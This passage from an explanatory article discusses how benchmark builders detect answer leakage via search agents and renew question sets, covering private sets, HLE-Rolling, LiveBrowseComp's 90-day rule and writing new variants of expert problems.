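Changes in search engines are harder to notice because companies rarely announce them in detail. A useful check is to run the same few dozen queries every month and save the results pages. If AI answers start to appear on many more of those pages, or a website that solves a question moves from the fifth page of results to the first, a retest is due.

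The risk from published answers tends to grow as a question set ages. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the research agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and checked whether it retrieved pages that gave away the answer. This happened for about 24% of questions in MedMCQA, a 2022 set based on medical entrance exams that many study sites have copied. For MedXpertQA, released in 2025, the figure was about 1%.

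Age is only part of the explanation, since the same agent found answers for only about 3% of questions in MedQA, which is older than MedMCQA. The choice of agent also matters. When Wang and colleagues gave 100 MedQA questions to Google's Gemini Deep Research, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. A builder who checks for leaks with only one agent could therefore miss most of them.

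Even if none of these events occurs, someone may post a worked solution to a similar problem without the builder finding out. For the web-only condition, a reasonable default is to let the claim expire after about a year and then retest 50 questions.

### Four ways to renew a question set

**Retiring questions.** Suppose that a retest of 50 out of 200 questions finds 10 that people can now solve. Dropping those 10 would lower the solvable share only from 20% to about 16%, because about 30 of the 150 untested questions are probably solvable too. Retirement works properly after a full retest, which costs four times as much. Retiring questions also makes scores hard to compare over time, so the builder has to number each version and list what changed. Repeated rounds will gradually increase the share of wrong answer keys, as a stricter failure rule does.

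The builder can keep a question in the set and relabel it by adding a line to its record, such as "web only: resistant, March 2026; chat assistant: solved, November 2026". This takes almost no work beyond the retest. It suits the most common case today, in which AI can answer a question that people still can't look up unaided. Researchers who block AI tools can keep using such a question. A question that people can now solve with the web alone is no longer suitable for most oversight experiments, but it can still help to check whether validators are making an effort.

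**Keeping a private set.** Phan and colleagues held back some of their questions from the start, and after the release they made a second private set from thousands of late submissions. The private sets are meant to detect models that have learned the public questions, because such models should do worse on the private ones.

The same comparison works for people. If non-experts with unrestricted browsers solve 30% of the public questions and 20% of comparable private ones, leaked answers are a likely cause. A gap of that size could easily be chance with 50 questions in each group, but probably not with 200.

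Keeping the questions secret protects only their wording and the answer key, since a lecturer can still explain online the reaction that a question asks about. It also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version of Humanity's Last Exam that they will update regularly with corrections and new questions, mainly so that researchers have a test to move to when models approach the maximum score on the original. Their paper already credits more than 50 contributors to HLE-Rolling. The updates keep the exam hard for models, but they don't renew a claim about how hard the questions are for people unless non-experts also try the new ones.

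*LiveBrowseComp* is stricter and requires each question to have at least one clue from the 90 days before the team built the set. The writers start from databases of recent events, including films, sports results, earthquakes and software flaws. Checkers then look for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and drop the question if they can replace them all. The 90-day boundary is approximate because some facts leak before their official date.

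The rule takes a lot of work to maintain, because today's recent facts will be in the training data of later models. For the 335 finished questions, the 30-minute difficulty screen alone took about 500 person-hours. Repeating it every 90 days would take around 2,000 person-hours a year, not counting the writing, the other checks and the rejected questions.

### Why recent facts are a poor test of expertise

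The 90-day rule works well for testing search agents because it keeps them from relying on memory. It makes little difference to people, who presumably never remembered many of the answers anyway. A builder who wants questions that people can't look up therefore gains almost nothing from recency.

Recency also removes the advantage that experts are supposed to have. One of the set's questions asks for the title of an eight-minute film released in March 2026, using clues about its two production companies and its themes. A professor of film studies is unlikely to know it and would have to search for it, so the gap between experts and non-experts would be close to zero. A question about a recent discovery in chemistry would have a similar problem, because few chemists will have read about it. Its answer key would also be less reliable than one based on established knowledge, because there has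 been little time for anyone to find errors in the discovery.

Oversight research also needs a model that answers questions more accurately than its supervisor, but on very recent facts even a model with search may do no better than a person who searches patiently.

A better way to renew a test of expertise is to write new problems that depend on old principles. The chemist whose question starts at −78 °C could choose a different compound or keep the mixture cold. An expert can solve the new version with the same training, and a leaked answer to the original won't match it.

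A leaked explanation is a bigger threat, because a non-expert could follow the same steps with the new compound. The builder should have a few non-experts read the published solution to the original question before they try the variant. If most of them succeed, changing the compound wasn't enough, and the chemist needs a problem that depends on a different principle.
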